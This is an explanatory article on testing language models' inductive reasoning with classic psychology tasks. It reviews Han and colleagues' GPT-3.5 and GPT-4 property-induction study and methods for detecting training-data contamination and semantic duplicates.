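# Designing tests of inductive reasoning for language models that have read the classic experiments

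## Inductive reasoning, its classic experiments, and how a model can know them in advance

Inductive reasoning is reasoning to a conclusion that the evidence makes likely but does not guarantee. For example, a person who has watched several robins eat worms may expect the next robin to eat worms too. Psychologists have studied such inferences in the laboratory for more than sixty years, and they have a set of short tests whose usual results they know well.

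Researchers have borrowed these tests from psychology to study how language models reason. A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of existing writing. That writing probably includes the tests and the papers that report how people answer them. A model can therefore score well on a classic test either by reasoning about the evidence in the question or by recalling the published result, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

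### Induction and deduction

In a deductive argument, the conclusion follows with certainty from the premises (the statements offered as evidence). If all birds have some property and sparrows are birds, then sparrows have it. In an inductive argument, the premises can be true and the conclusion false. If robins have the property, for example, sparrows probably have it too, but they might not. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* that most everyday problems are inductive because everyday information is sparse, noisy or uncertain. Heit (2000), in *Properties of inductive reasoning*, gives the example of a burglary. After one break-in, a householder thinks another is rather likely, but the many evenings without a burglary are also relevant, as is whether nearby houses have been burgled recently.

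Logic determines whether a deductive argument is valid, but there is no comparable standard for how strong an inductive argument is. David Hume argued in 1748 that induction has no logical justification. Psychologists have mostly set that problem aside and instead ask people how convincing various arguments are, then look for patterns in the replies. On many classic tests, the "right" answer is therefore the one most participants gave, and anyone who has read the paper already knows it.

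### Property induction

The best-studied test of this kind is property induction, also called category-based induction, in which participants judge whether a property known to hold of some categories also holds of another. It goes back to a 1975 study by Lance Rips, which Heit describes. Rips asked participants to suppose that every member of one species on a small island had a new contagious disease, and then to estimate what proportion of each other species would have it. Participants extended the disease more readily from rabbits to dogs than from rabbits to bears. They also extended it more readily from a typical bird, the bluejay, than from an atypical one, the goose. But they were about as willing to draw conclusions about geese as about bluejays, so typicality mattered only for the species known to have the disease.

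How far people generalize can also depend on the property. In a 1983 experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, which Heit also reviews, participants who heard that one member of an imaginary tribe was obese hesitated to conclude much about the rest of the tribe. When they heard that one sample of an imaginary substance, "floridium", conducted electricity, they readily concluded that most or all floridium does. Their answers drew on the single case and on their knowledge that body weight varies within a community, while samples of one substance tend to behave alike.

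To keep such knowledge out, experimenters use a blank property, one the reasoner knows nothing about, such as "has property P". Han and colleagues also give the example of sesamoid bones, which are real but which few people have opinions about. People find "Robins have property P, therefore sparrows have property P" stronger than the same argument with geese in place of sparrows. Because the property is blank, the difference must come from what they believe about robins, sparrows and geese.

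### The phenomena

*Category-based induction* (Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, 1990) described thirteen phenomena, which are regular patterns in how people judge inductive arguments. Most are comparisons between a stronger and a weaker argument. The table gives six, with example pairs from Han and colleagues. The arrow stands for "therefore", so "robin → all birds" means "robins have property P, therefore all birds have property P".

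| Phenomenon | Argument people find stronger | Argument people find weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | robin, bluejay → sparrow | robin, bluejay → goose |
| Typicality | robin → all birds | penguin → all birds |
| Diversity | hippo, hamster → all mammals | hippo, rhino → all mammals |
| Monotonicity | sparrow, eagle, hawk → all birds | sparrow, eagle → all birds |
| Non-monotonicity | crow, peacock → all birds | crow, peacock, rabbit → all birds |
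| Inclusion fallacy | robin → all birds | robin → ostrich |

Diversity is less obvious than similarity and typicality. If hippos have a property, learning that hamsters have it too is better evidence than learning that rhinos do that all mammals have it. Hippos and rhinos are so alike that a property they share could belong only to large, thick-skinned animals, whereas hippos and hamsters have little in common beyond being mammals.

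Inductive arguments are usually monotonic, meaning that another supporting example makes them stronger. An argument is non-monotonic when the added example weakens it, which tends to happen when the example comes from outside the group in question. For example, if crows and peacocks share a property, that suggests other birds have it too. If rabbits also have it, the property no longer looks specific to birds, and three scattered species are weak evidence about animals in general. How people respond to an added example also depends on how they think it was chosen.

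Unlike the rest, the inclusion fallacy is plainly a mistake. If all birds have property P, then ostriches have it, so the conclusion about ostriches cannot be less probable than the conclusion about all birds. Yet people told that robins have P often judge the conclusion about all birds more probable, apparently because robins are typical birds but very unlike ostriches. Han and colleagues doubt that this fallacy is a suitable target for an AI model. A tester who includes it has to decide in advance whether to score models on agreement with people or with logic.

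Some of these phenomena are better supported than others. Heit's review found mixed evidence that children treat diverse evidence as stronger, and signs that too much diversity may not strengthen an argument even for adults. At least some of the patterns are robust among American college students but do not carry over well to other populations.

### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson and colleagues proposed a single formula, the similarity-coverage model, to account for these patterns. It predicts the strength of an argument from the similarity between its premises and conclusion, and from coverage, which measures how well the premises represent the wider category that contains them.

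Coverage is the average similarity between each member of the category and the premise it most resembles. The category is the smallest one that includes all the premises and the conclusion, such as birds for an argument from robins to sparrows, and animals for an argument that also mentions rabbits.

For a specific conclusion, one about a single kind of animal, the formula is:

strength = α × (highest similarity between any premise and the conclusion) + (1 − α) × coverage

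The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a given reasoner relies on direct similarity. For a general conclusion, which is about a whole category rather than a single animal, the model takes each category member's similarity to the premise closest to it and averages these values. This is the same calculation as coverage. When the conclusion category is also the smallest one that includes the premises, the two terms are equal, so α drops out and the argument's strength equals its coverage.

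Suppose an island has exactly four kinds of animal, which form two similar pairs: the dorvel and the mippen, and the trasket and the lonfer. On a scale from 0 to 1, each animal has similarity 1 to itself, 0.8 to the other member of its pair, and 0.2 to either animal in the other pair. The conclusion is that all four have property P.

| Premises | Dorvel | Mippen | Trasket | Lonfer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
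| dorvel | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| dorvel, mippen | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| dorvel, trasket | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

Each row gives every animal's similarity to its closest premise, and the last column is the average. Adding the mippen to the dorvel raises the strength by only 0.05, since the two are already fairly similar. Adding the trasket raises it by 0.35, because the trasket is also similar to the lonfer, and this larger gain from more varied premises is the diversity effect. The table also explains monotonicity. Another premise from the island can't lower any animal's closest similarity, so coverage never falls.

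The formula also predicts the inclusion fallacy. With α at 0.5, the argument from the dorvel to the lonfer has a strength of 0.375, the average of the direct similarity (0.2) and the coverage (0.55). The argument from the dorvel to all four animals scores 0.55. So the formula ranks the broader conclusion above a narrower one that it logically contains, as people do. The formula describes human judgment and is not meant as a standard of good reasoning.

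Showing non-monotonicity requires a premise from outside the animal category. Suppose the island also has four invented plants, paired in the same way as the animals and with similarity 0 to every animal. The argument from the dorvel and the trasket to "all four animals" has a strength of 0.90. Adding the premise that one of the plants has property P leaves the similarity term at 0.90, because the premises match the four animals as well as before. But the smallest category that includes the premises and the conclusion is now all eight living things, and coverage of those eight is only 0.725. With α at 0.5, the strength drops to about 0.81.

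The set of four animals cannot show the typicality effect, because each animal alone gives a coverage of 0.55, so none is more typical than the others. The set also cannot cleanly show the diversity effect for a specific conclusion. The dorvel and the trasket together support a conclusion about the lonfer much better than the dorvel and the mippen do, but the trasket is also very similar to the lonfer, so similarity alone would predict the same result.

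### The 2-4-6 task

In the other classic kind of test, participants collect the evidence themselves. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down further sets of three numbers, and after each set Wason said whether it fitted. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Only six students got it right at the first announcement; 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced any. People who go wrong usually suspect "numbers going up by two" and try sets such as 8, 10, 12. Every set that fits the suspected rule also fits the real one, so a "yes" can't reveal the mistake. A "no" may not help either, because a set such as 6, 4, 2 breaks both rules. Only a set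 that breaks the suspected rule and still gets a "yes", such as 1, 2, 9, can show that the suspected rule is wrong. The students who were right first time had tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, against fewer than four for those who were wrong.

Unlike property induction, this task has a correct answer that does not depend on what most people say. The answer is also famous, so someone who remembers it can announce the rule without trying a single set.

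### What a language model may have met

Developers build a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of a text, either a word or part of a word. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual next piece more probable. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue most kinds of text plausibly. Developers then usually train it further on questions paired with good answers. The finished model can often reproduce passages that occurred many times in its training text, and it has learned much of what the documents had in common, but it does not keep the documents themselves to consult.

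Research papers make up a good share of this training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model whose developers publish its training data, lists about 84 million academic documents, which account for 13.6% of a pretraining mix of some six trillion tokens. The 1990 paper on category-based induction has 604 citations in the Scopus database, and many of the citing papers will restate its findings. Models can sometimes identify an experiment from its materials alone. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, gave the exact title of the source paper for 29 of 175 published experiments.

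A model's training text can help it with a classic test by containing the exact item, a close copy of it, the task format, or the published finding that gives the expected answer.

The exact item is the simplest case. The model has met the very question, word for word, perhaps with the answer beside it.

A close copy, also called a semantic duplicate, asks the same thing in other words or with small substitutions. Later papers produce these when they explain earlier ones. For instance, *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra and colleagues, 2021) prints the argument from robins to all birds next to the one from penguins to all birds, with "property γ" as the blank property. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the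 test item. Developers try to remove test material from their training data, but their filters mostly look for matching strings of characters. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran several standard filters over duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's training data, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

Such copies can raise scores a good deal. The same team trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those problems and by as much on the other half, for which the model had seen no copies. Scores on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned something particular to MuSR rather than how to reason better in general. But Olmo 3 was near chance on the detective puzzles to begin with, which weakens that evidence.

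Familiarity with a task's format can help a model even when every question is new. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. On ARC and HellaSwag, two sets of general-knowledge and commonsense questions, the newer models had no significant advantage over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed and the model asked to pick one, the newer models did much better than the older ones. Memorised questions can hardly explain this, since the questions had not changed. More likely, the newer models had practised multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such practice as cheating, and human participants also need to understand what the experimenter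 wants. But asking which of two arguments is stronger is also a format, and some models will have had more practice at it than others.

The published finding is the hardest of the four to avoid. A model that has learned that "people find diverse evidence more convincing" can apply that rule to any number of diversity questions, including ones nobody has yet written. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a private test built from published case reports is compromised from the start, even if its questions stay secret, because the reports are in the training data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a set of recommendations for building tests of language models, likewise warns that memory of partial answers or closely related information can undermine a result, as leaked questions can. The risk is greater for property induction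 than for most subjects because the finding is nearly the same as the answer key.

Angulo and colleagues would count the exact item and the close copy as one type, because keeping the test private would have prevented both. Experiments published decades ago can no longer be kept private, but a tester can still rewrite their items. Rewriting affects the exact item and the close copy quite differently.

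In the table's diversity item, hippos and hamsters make a better case than hippos and rhinos for a conclusion about all mammals. A tester might rewrite it as follows. An island has four kinds of animal. Dorvels and mippens look and live alike, as do traskets and lonfers, but the two pairs are very different from each other. A vet finds one unfamiliar enzyme in dorvels and mippens, and another in dorvels and traskets. Which enzyme is more likely to occur in all four animals?

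No earlier text contains these sentences, but the question is still a close copy of the old item. Replacing dorvel with hippo, mippen with rhino, trasket with hamster and the four animals with mammals restores the original. The model still compares two small bodies of evidence and picks one, and the published finding still applies directly. A model can choose the second enzyme just by recognizing that it was found in two unlike animals and applying the statement that varied evidence is stronger. A model that instead worked out which animals each pair of findings leaves unrepresented would make the same choice, so the tester could not tell from the answer which method was used.

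## Testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on property induction

In 2023, Han and colleagues, four psychologists at the University of Melbourne, gave people and two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 792 pairs of property-induction arguments and 1,168 single arguments. GPT-4 agreed with people on most of the classic phenomena. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, so the results no longer show what current AI can do. The study still matters for test design because the researchers took the obvious precaution of generating new items and remained unsure how GPT-4 had arrived at its answers.

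### The earlier study of GPT-3

The project began with GPT-3, a weaker model. In *Human-like property induction is a challenge for large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2022) tested it on eleven of the thirteen phenomena from the 1990 paper, leaving out two that do not compare a stronger argument with a weaker one. They generated 100 pairs of arguments for each phenomenon from a list of 129 animals. Each prompt contained one argument, for example stating that dogs have property P and asking whether this meant that bears have it. The researchers measured an argument's strength by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

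By this measure, GPT-3 showed six of the eleven phenomena to some extent, including similarity, typicality and specificity. Specificity is the tendency to find an argument stronger when its conclusion is narrower, for example when it goes from bluejays and falcons to all birds rather than to all animals. GPT-3 did not show diversity at all.

GPT-3's weakness could have come from what it had learned about animals or from how it used that knowledge. To find out which, the researchers used GPT-3's internal numerical representations of the animals to calculate how similar each pair was, and put those similarities into the similarity-coverage formula. They then compared the results with people's rankings of two sets of arguments from the 1990 paper. For 36 arguments about horses, the correlation was 0.92, almost as high as the formula's 0.95 with human similarity ratings. For 45 arguments about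 all mammals, it was 0.49, compared with 0.87 with human ratings. GPT-3's direct answers matched people's rankings much less well on both sets, so the model apparently had considerable relevant knowledge that it was not using as people do.

The researchers also tested five smaller predecessors of GPT-3 and found that the larger ones did no better. They concluded that a bigger model was unlikely to do better either. GPT-4 did far better the next year, but its training also differed from GPT-3's, so its success does not show that size made the difference.

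### Choosing the stronger of two arguments

The first experiment of the 2023 study used 24 categories each of mammals, birds and vehicles. Studies of property induction rarely use vehicles, and Han and colleagues wanted domains that differed in prominence in the models' training data.

For each phenomenon in each domain, the researchers filled a template with randomly chosen categories to make thousands of candidate pairs. Some pairs needed further restrictions. For example, the two arguments in a diversity pair share one premise and differ in the other. The researchers required the differing premise in the supposedly stronger argument to be no more typical, and no more similar to the conclusion, than its counterpart. This avoids confusing diversity with similarity, as happened with the lonfer. For non-monotonicity, they drew the extra premise from outside the domain, using a reptile for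 mammals, an insect for birds and a tool for vehicles.

From the candidates, they kept the 24 pairs for which the similarity-coverage formula predicted the largest difference in strength. They could not do this for specificity and non-monotonicity because their similarity ratings did not extend across domains, so they chose 24 pairs at random instead. With 24 pairs for each of eleven phenomena in each of three domains, the total was 792.

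The researchers recruited 120 people online and kept the 110 who passed the attention checks. Each person saw 70 pairs and rated on a six-point scale which argument was stronger, so each pair received about nine ratings. GPT-4 answered each pair once per prompt, at a setting that makes the model give its most probable answer. The researchers tried four prompts and reported the results from the one that worked best. It described the model as an expert on living things (or on objects, for vehicles) and asked for written reasoning before the choice. The human participants received neither instruction. GPT-3.5 got the same prompt, though the researchers had picked it for GPT-4. Choosing a prompt by its results on the test items gives GPT-4 a small advantage, but the researchers wanted to be reasonably sure that poor wording was not holding the model back.

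They analysed the choices with a sign test, which counts only the direction of each preference, not its strength. A reasoner with no real preference would choose the predicted argument in about 12 of 24 pairs. Choosing it in 18 or more would be statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.02), while 17 would fall just short (p = 0.06).

The table shows in how many of the three domains each group significantly preferred the argument that the 1990 theory predicts. "Reversed" marks domains where the group significantly preferred the other argument.

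| Phenomenon | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Typicality | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Specificity | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Monotonicity, general conclusion | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Monotonicity, specific conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Diversity, general conclusion | 0 (1 reversed) | 2 | 0 |
| Diversity, specific conclusion | 0 (1 reversed) | 0 | 0 |
| Non-monotonicity, general conclusion | 3 | 1 | 0 (3 reversed) |
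| Non-monotonicity, specific conclusion | 2 | 0 (3 reversed) | 0 (3 reversed) |
| Asymmetry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inclusion fallacy | 0 (1 reversed) | 0 (2 reversed) | 0 |

Asymmetry is the finding that an argument from a typical animal to a less typical one, such as from mice to bats, seems stronger than the reverse argument. It is one of the less reliable phenomena, and neither people nor the models showed it consistently.

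GPT-4 matched people well on similarity, typicality, specificity and monotonicity. It clearly disagreed with them only on non-monotonicity with specific conclusions. People generally find "flies have property P, therefore bees do" stronger than the same argument with orangutans added, but GPT-4 preferred the longer argument in all three domains. For this pair, it wrote that a property found in two different animals is more likely to occur in bees as well. With general conclusions, GPT-4 agreed with people on birds but had no reliable preference on mammals or vehicles.

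Surprisingly, the human participants did not show the expected diversity effect in any domain, and in two of the six comparisons they significantly preferred the less varied evidence. Han and colleagues found no obvious fault in their materials. They suggest that after judging dozens of arguments on subjects as different as hedgehogs and zeppelins, participants may no longer have noticed the smaller differences within a pair. GPT-4 did show the expected effect for mammals and birds. A tester would count this as a success when comparing GPT-4 with the 1990 paper, but as a departure from human judgment when comparing it with the new participants.

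The rows of the table are also not fully independent. The predicted answer is the argument with more premises in every monotonicity pair and the one with fewer in every non-monotonicity pair. A program that always chose the argument with more premises would therefore get all the monotonicity pairs right and all the non-monotonicity pairs wrong. GPT-3.5's results in the table fit that pattern exactly, so its only apparent success may have involved no reasoning about animals. However, an appendix to the paper reports different figures for GPT-3.5, with the predicted monotonicity effect in only two of six comparisons, so the pattern may not be stable. GPT-4 was not merely counting premises, because it agreed with people on birds.

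### The effect of argument order

GPT-3.5's answers often seemed to depend on superficial features of the prompt, such as which argument came first. It also favoured the ends of the six-point scale, while people mostly stayed near the middle.

If a model prefers arguments in one position, whether it appears to show a phenomenon can depend on how the tester presents the items and records the answers. Suppose a model compares two arguments about the whole island, one from the dorvel and the trasket and the other from the dorvel and the mippen. It gives the argument with more varied evidence a 90% chance of being stronger when that argument comes first and a 20% chance when it comes second. The average over both orders is 55%, which suggests a weak diversity effect. If the tester instead shows each item once, with the arguments in random order, and records only the model's choice, the model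 picks the argument with more varied evidence about half the time and seems to be guessing.

Han and colleagues say this is why GPT-3 showed similarity, typicality and specificity effects in 2022 but GPT-3.5 did not in 2023. They write that the earlier evaluation included both orders, which masked the model's sensitivity to position. But the 2022 paper describes asking about one argument at a time, and it used an older version of the model, so order may not fully explain the difference.

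### Rating single arguments

Real arguments often involve several phenomena at once, and these can conflict. Flamingos and albatrosses, for example, are varied evidence about birds, but neither is a typical bird. A model that remembers the findings on diversity and typicality still has to work out how to weigh one against the other. Graded ratings are therefore somewhat harder to produce from memory than a choice between two arguments built to differ in one respect.

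The second experiment collected such ratings. For each domain, Han and colleagues generated 100 two-premise arguments with a general conclusion and 100 with a specific one, spread evenly over the range of strengths that the similarity-coverage formula predicts. Splitting these into one-premise arguments brought the total to 1,168. Each of 610 participants rated 42 arguments on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 100 (very likely).

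The researchers compared ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. To check the method, they had 40 more people rate the 36 arguments about horses from the 1990 paper. These ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the original participants' rankings, so even two groups of people can differ considerably on this task when one ranks and the other rates.

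The researchers used the similarity-coverage formula with human similarity ratings as a benchmark. GPT-4 came close to this benchmark on arguments with specific conclusions. The formula agreed better with people on mammals and birds, and GPT-4 agreed better on vehicles. On one-premise arguments with general conclusions, GPT-3.5 agreed with people better than GPT-4 did in all three domains, and GPT-4's ratings for mammals had no correlation with people's. People's ratings of two-premise arguments with general conclusions were too inconsistent to use for comparing the models.

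The researchers suspect that the cause was GPT-4's later training with human feedback, which OpenAI used partly to discourage it from making claims without evidence. A claim about all mammals based on one animal goes far beyond the evidence. In a chat version of GPT-3.5, almost a quarter of the responses to general arguments mentioned neutrality or said that the answer was difficult to determine. If this explanation is right, some of the low correlations reflect reluctance to commit to an answer, which a tester could easily mistake for poor reasoning.

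The study also repeated the 2022 hybrid in a new form. The researchers asked each model to rate the similarity of every pair of categories from 0 to 20, then put these ratings into the similarity-coverage formula with α set to 0.5. This let them test whether the formula's output or the model's direct rating of the same argument agreed better with people. If the formula did better, that would suggest that the model had sound knowledge of the categories but used it poorly.

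For specific conclusions, the formula did better than GPT-3.5's direct ratings in four of six sets of arguments and worse in none. It did better than GPT-4's in three sets and worse in two. GPT-4 therefore seemed to make fuller use than GPT-3.5 of what it knew about these categories. For general conclusions, however, the formula did better than GPT-4's direct ratings in two of the three one-premise sets but gave GPT-3.5 no consistent benefit.

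The hybrid can show whether a model's weakness lies in its knowledge or in how it uses that knowledge, but it cannot show where a good method came from. GPT-4 might have combined similarities sensibly because it had worked out how the evidence bore on the conclusion, or because it had read many descriptions of how people do so.

### What GPT-4 may have read

Han and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4's training data might partly explain its high performance. They had generated most of the arguments for the project, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen those exact arguments. But its training data presumably contained many discussions of property induction, probably including the 1990 paper. OpenAI has not published the data, so they could not check.

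Because the study generated its items randomly, recall of exact items is a poor explanation of the results. Someone might have published the argument from robins to all birds, but probably not the hundreds of combinations in the study, and particularly not those about trams and hovercraft. GPT-4's success with vehicles also shows that it was not just repeating facts about the animals in the classic examples.

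The design protects much less against a model using close copies of the test items or published findings. Every pair follows a template from the 1990 paper with new categories in the slots, so a model that had learned the typicality finding needed only to know which birds and vehicles are typical to predict people's answers. The researchers made this easier by keeping the pairs with the largest predicted differences, for which the published theory gives its clearest answers. That selection was sensible for testing whether GPT-4 agrees with people, since noise would have hidden small differences, but it is less helpful for finding out why.

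GPT-4's written reasoning does not resolve the question either. On the typicality example, the model explained that robins are "more representative of the typical bird", which is a good reason but also the one in the literature.

The failure on non-monotonicity counts against only the simplest version of the recall explanation, in which the model has the 1990 paper's findings ready to apply. The paper reports non-monotonicity along with the other phenomena, so such a model should have got those items right. It should also have shown a diversity effect for specific conclusions, an effect the paper also reports. But a model relying on remembered generalizations could easily have learned that more examples make a stronger case without learning the exceptions, because the general idea occurs in all kinds of writing and the exceptions occur mainly in a specialist literature.

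A model that reasoned about each item could fail in the same way. If it treated every new example as further evidence that the property is widespread, it would prefer the argument with the orangutan. This preference may not be an error, because people's preference for the shorter argument seems to depend on assuming that someone chose the examples to be helpful. Han and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a model that differs from people may be reasoning better. The one clear failure therefore fits both explanations of the successes.

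The paper's appendices include smaller tests that also bear on recall. The researchers gave GPT-4 ten further pairs taken from published experiments or modelled on them. One pair concerns whether German shepherds can bite through wire. People find it more convincing to hear that poodles can than that Dobermanns can, presumably because a German shepherd should manage anything a poodle can. GPT-4 chose the Dobermanns, explaining that they are more like German shepherds. It favoured general similarity on all four pairs in which the particular property should have mattered more. So a model will not necessarily give the published answer to a published item. However, these were single responses to single questions, and the researchers describe such results as little more than anecdotal.

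### Later models

Han and colleagues published the final article in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2024, and they released their data so that others could test newer models. Apparently, no one has published a rerun of the eleven phenomena on models from 2025 or 2026. More recent work on property induction addresses other questions. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) examines how the ability develops during training, and *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) examines how the wording of a statement constrains what models infer from it.

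In the closest follow-up, *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025), Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues start from GPT-4's failure on non-monotonicity. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, on a game in which a computer program produces a few numbers and the player judges which others it might produce. After 93, 43, 83 and 53, people tend to expect more numbers ending in 3, even though "odd numbers" fits just as well, because a program that produced any odd number would be unlikely to give four ending in 3. With only the basic question, the models showed little sign of this reasoning. They showed more when the prompt also listed properties of each number, such as being odd or divisible by 3, and GPT-4o came close to the human pattern. The earlier failure may therefore have come more from which possibilities the models considered than from an inability to weigh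 them.

The models of 2026 can still differ from people on this game. In one case that Wu and colleagues describe, the program produced 15, 39 and 35. Only two of eleven participants (18%) thought it likely to produce 41, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run because all the numbers were odd. Wu and colleagues chose this example because the gap was large, and the models' answer is reasonable. Across all their text experiments, which cover many kinds of everyday judgment, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, against a human benchmark of 93%. GPT-5.2 scored 51%, about the same as the much older GPT-4o at 52%. Greater general ability evidently does not bring a model's judgments steadily closer to people's, so we can't infer from the progress since GPT-4 how a current model would answer the question about flies,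 orangutans and bees.

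## Checking what a model has already seen

Han and colleagues could only guess what was in GPT-4's training data. A tester can do somewhat better with four checks. The easiest, and a sensible one to start with, is to ask the model whether it knows the study. The tester can then search whatever training data is public, examine the probabilities the model assigns to the test items, and remove parts of each question to see whether the model still gives the expected answers. All four checks are better at detecting familiar items than knowledge of a published finding, which is the larger worry for property induction.

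### Asking the model to name the study

Wu and colleagues ran this check on 175 experiments from 59 papers. Each request contained the instructions, the questions and up to 40 example trials from one experiment, but no names, other identifying details or human responses. Each model had to give the paper's title, authors and year from memory, describe any mathematical model the paper had proposed, and state its confidence. The researchers told the models that an honest "unknown" was more useful than an invented title.

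Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 29 exact titles, Gemini 3 Flash gave 18, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave 5. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had an average success rate of 0.11%, compared with 3.26% for proprietary models.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether models answered more like people on studies they recognized. For each experiment, they measured how closely the title a model gave matched the true one, letter by letter, and correlated this with how well the model's answers fit the human data. The correlations for the three models were between 0.10 and 0.12, and none was statistically significant. They concluded that recognition alone does not seem to affect the fit.

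A modest effect is still possible. With at most 175 experiments, an observed correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value from slightly below zero to about 0.25. Matching titles by their letters is also a crude measure, since a wrong title can share many letters with the right one. And a model can have learned an experiment's result without being able to reproduce the paper's title.

That last point matters most for property induction, because a model could have learned the diversity finding from dozens of textbooks without connecting it to any particular paper. A tester can therefore also show the model a test item, such as the question about the enzymes in dorvels, mippens and traskets, and ask what psychologists know about questions of this kind. If the model replies that people prefer varied evidence, the invented animals have not hidden the item's link to the research. The tester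 should ask this in a separate conversation from the test, since the question would cue the model to the literature. Even then, a correct reply shows only that the model could have used the finding during the test.

Models occasionally show that they recognise a test without being asked. For example, when Gemini 3 reasoned about ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, it used the puzzles' standard colour codes, which the prompt had not mentioned.

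### Searching the training data

If a model's training data is public, as with Olmo 3, the tester can search that data directly for the test items. Tools such as infini-gram count how often an exact phrase occurs in several large open collections. Searching for fragments as well as whole items helps, because a paper may print an argument as a table row or spread it over two sentences. A search for "hippos and hamsters" could find discussions that a search for the full argument would miss.

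Even this simple kind of search can reveal serious problems. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles. The model's score on those puzzles, which its developers had reported, rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. The developers had filtered their data for test material but missed these copies, and have since corrected the error.

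### Finding semantic duplicates

An exact search cannot find copies that use different words. To find these, Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model, which converts each passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar content get similar lists. They converted a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. Then they compared each test item with every converted passage and kept the closest 0.1%.

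Two programming exercises can both be about sorting a list and still need different solutions, so similar content alone does not make two passages duplicates. The researchers therefore took up to 100 of the close passages per item from each training dataset and had Gemini 3 Flash judge them. A passage counted as a duplicate if it set the same task as the item, set a more general task that included it, or supplied the idea needed to solve it. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the passages that Flash had counted as duplicates.

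The researchers also labelled 190 pairs themselves to check the first judge's reliability. The judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. It missed a much larger share of the real duplicates, including 30.4% of the competition problems in which either the training passage or the test item covered only part of the other's task. The published counts are therefore probably too low.

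Even so, duplicates were common. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The researchers found none for the MuSR story puzzles. Duplicates were also easy to miss. The closest passage was a duplicate for only 28% of the Codeforces problems, and the researchers found duplicates for most of the others only by looking further down the list.

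The researchers estimated from the MBPP results that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item. That rate may not apply to property induction, because beginners' programming exercises appear online in many versions, while arguments about robins and hippos appear mainly in psychology papers and teaching materials.

### What training on duplicates does to scores

Besides the experiment that raised Olmo 3's MuSR scores by about 20 points, Spiesberger and colleagues ran a more realistic one at the rate they had estimated. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded versions of 125 MuSR puzzles, four for each puzzle, and tested the resulting models on 125 other puzzles. Compared with training on the original 10,000 examples, this raised accuracy by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 points for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 11.4 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

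Part of Olmo 3's advantage arose because the score of the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the middle and the end of training. Each puzzle had a realistic number of duplicates, but the experiment duplicated all 125 at once, so 5% of the training examples resembled MuSR. A model trained on trillions of words that included only a few reworded puzzles would presumably gain less.

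The results also depended on the subject. Training on reworded solutions to half of MBPP raised accuracy on the other half by 7 points. It also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate set of programming exercises, from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned something more broadly useful. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Passages with similar content that weren't duplicates gave no clear gain on any of the three sets.

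Very small models behave differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Accuracy rose sharply at around 100 copies. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell to nearly zero, as low as for models that had never seen the test. The models had memorised text without learning any mathematics they could apply elsewhere.

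The largest of them had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a twentieth as many as the Olmo 3 version that Spiesberger and colleagues used. They could solve almost no MATH problems without the copies, whereas Olmo 3 already answered 66% of the MuSR puzzles correctly before the extra training. A capable model probably has more skill that such training can build on. Rewording an item may therefore prevent a small model from using what it memorized, while a large model still gets most of the benefit of having seen something similar.

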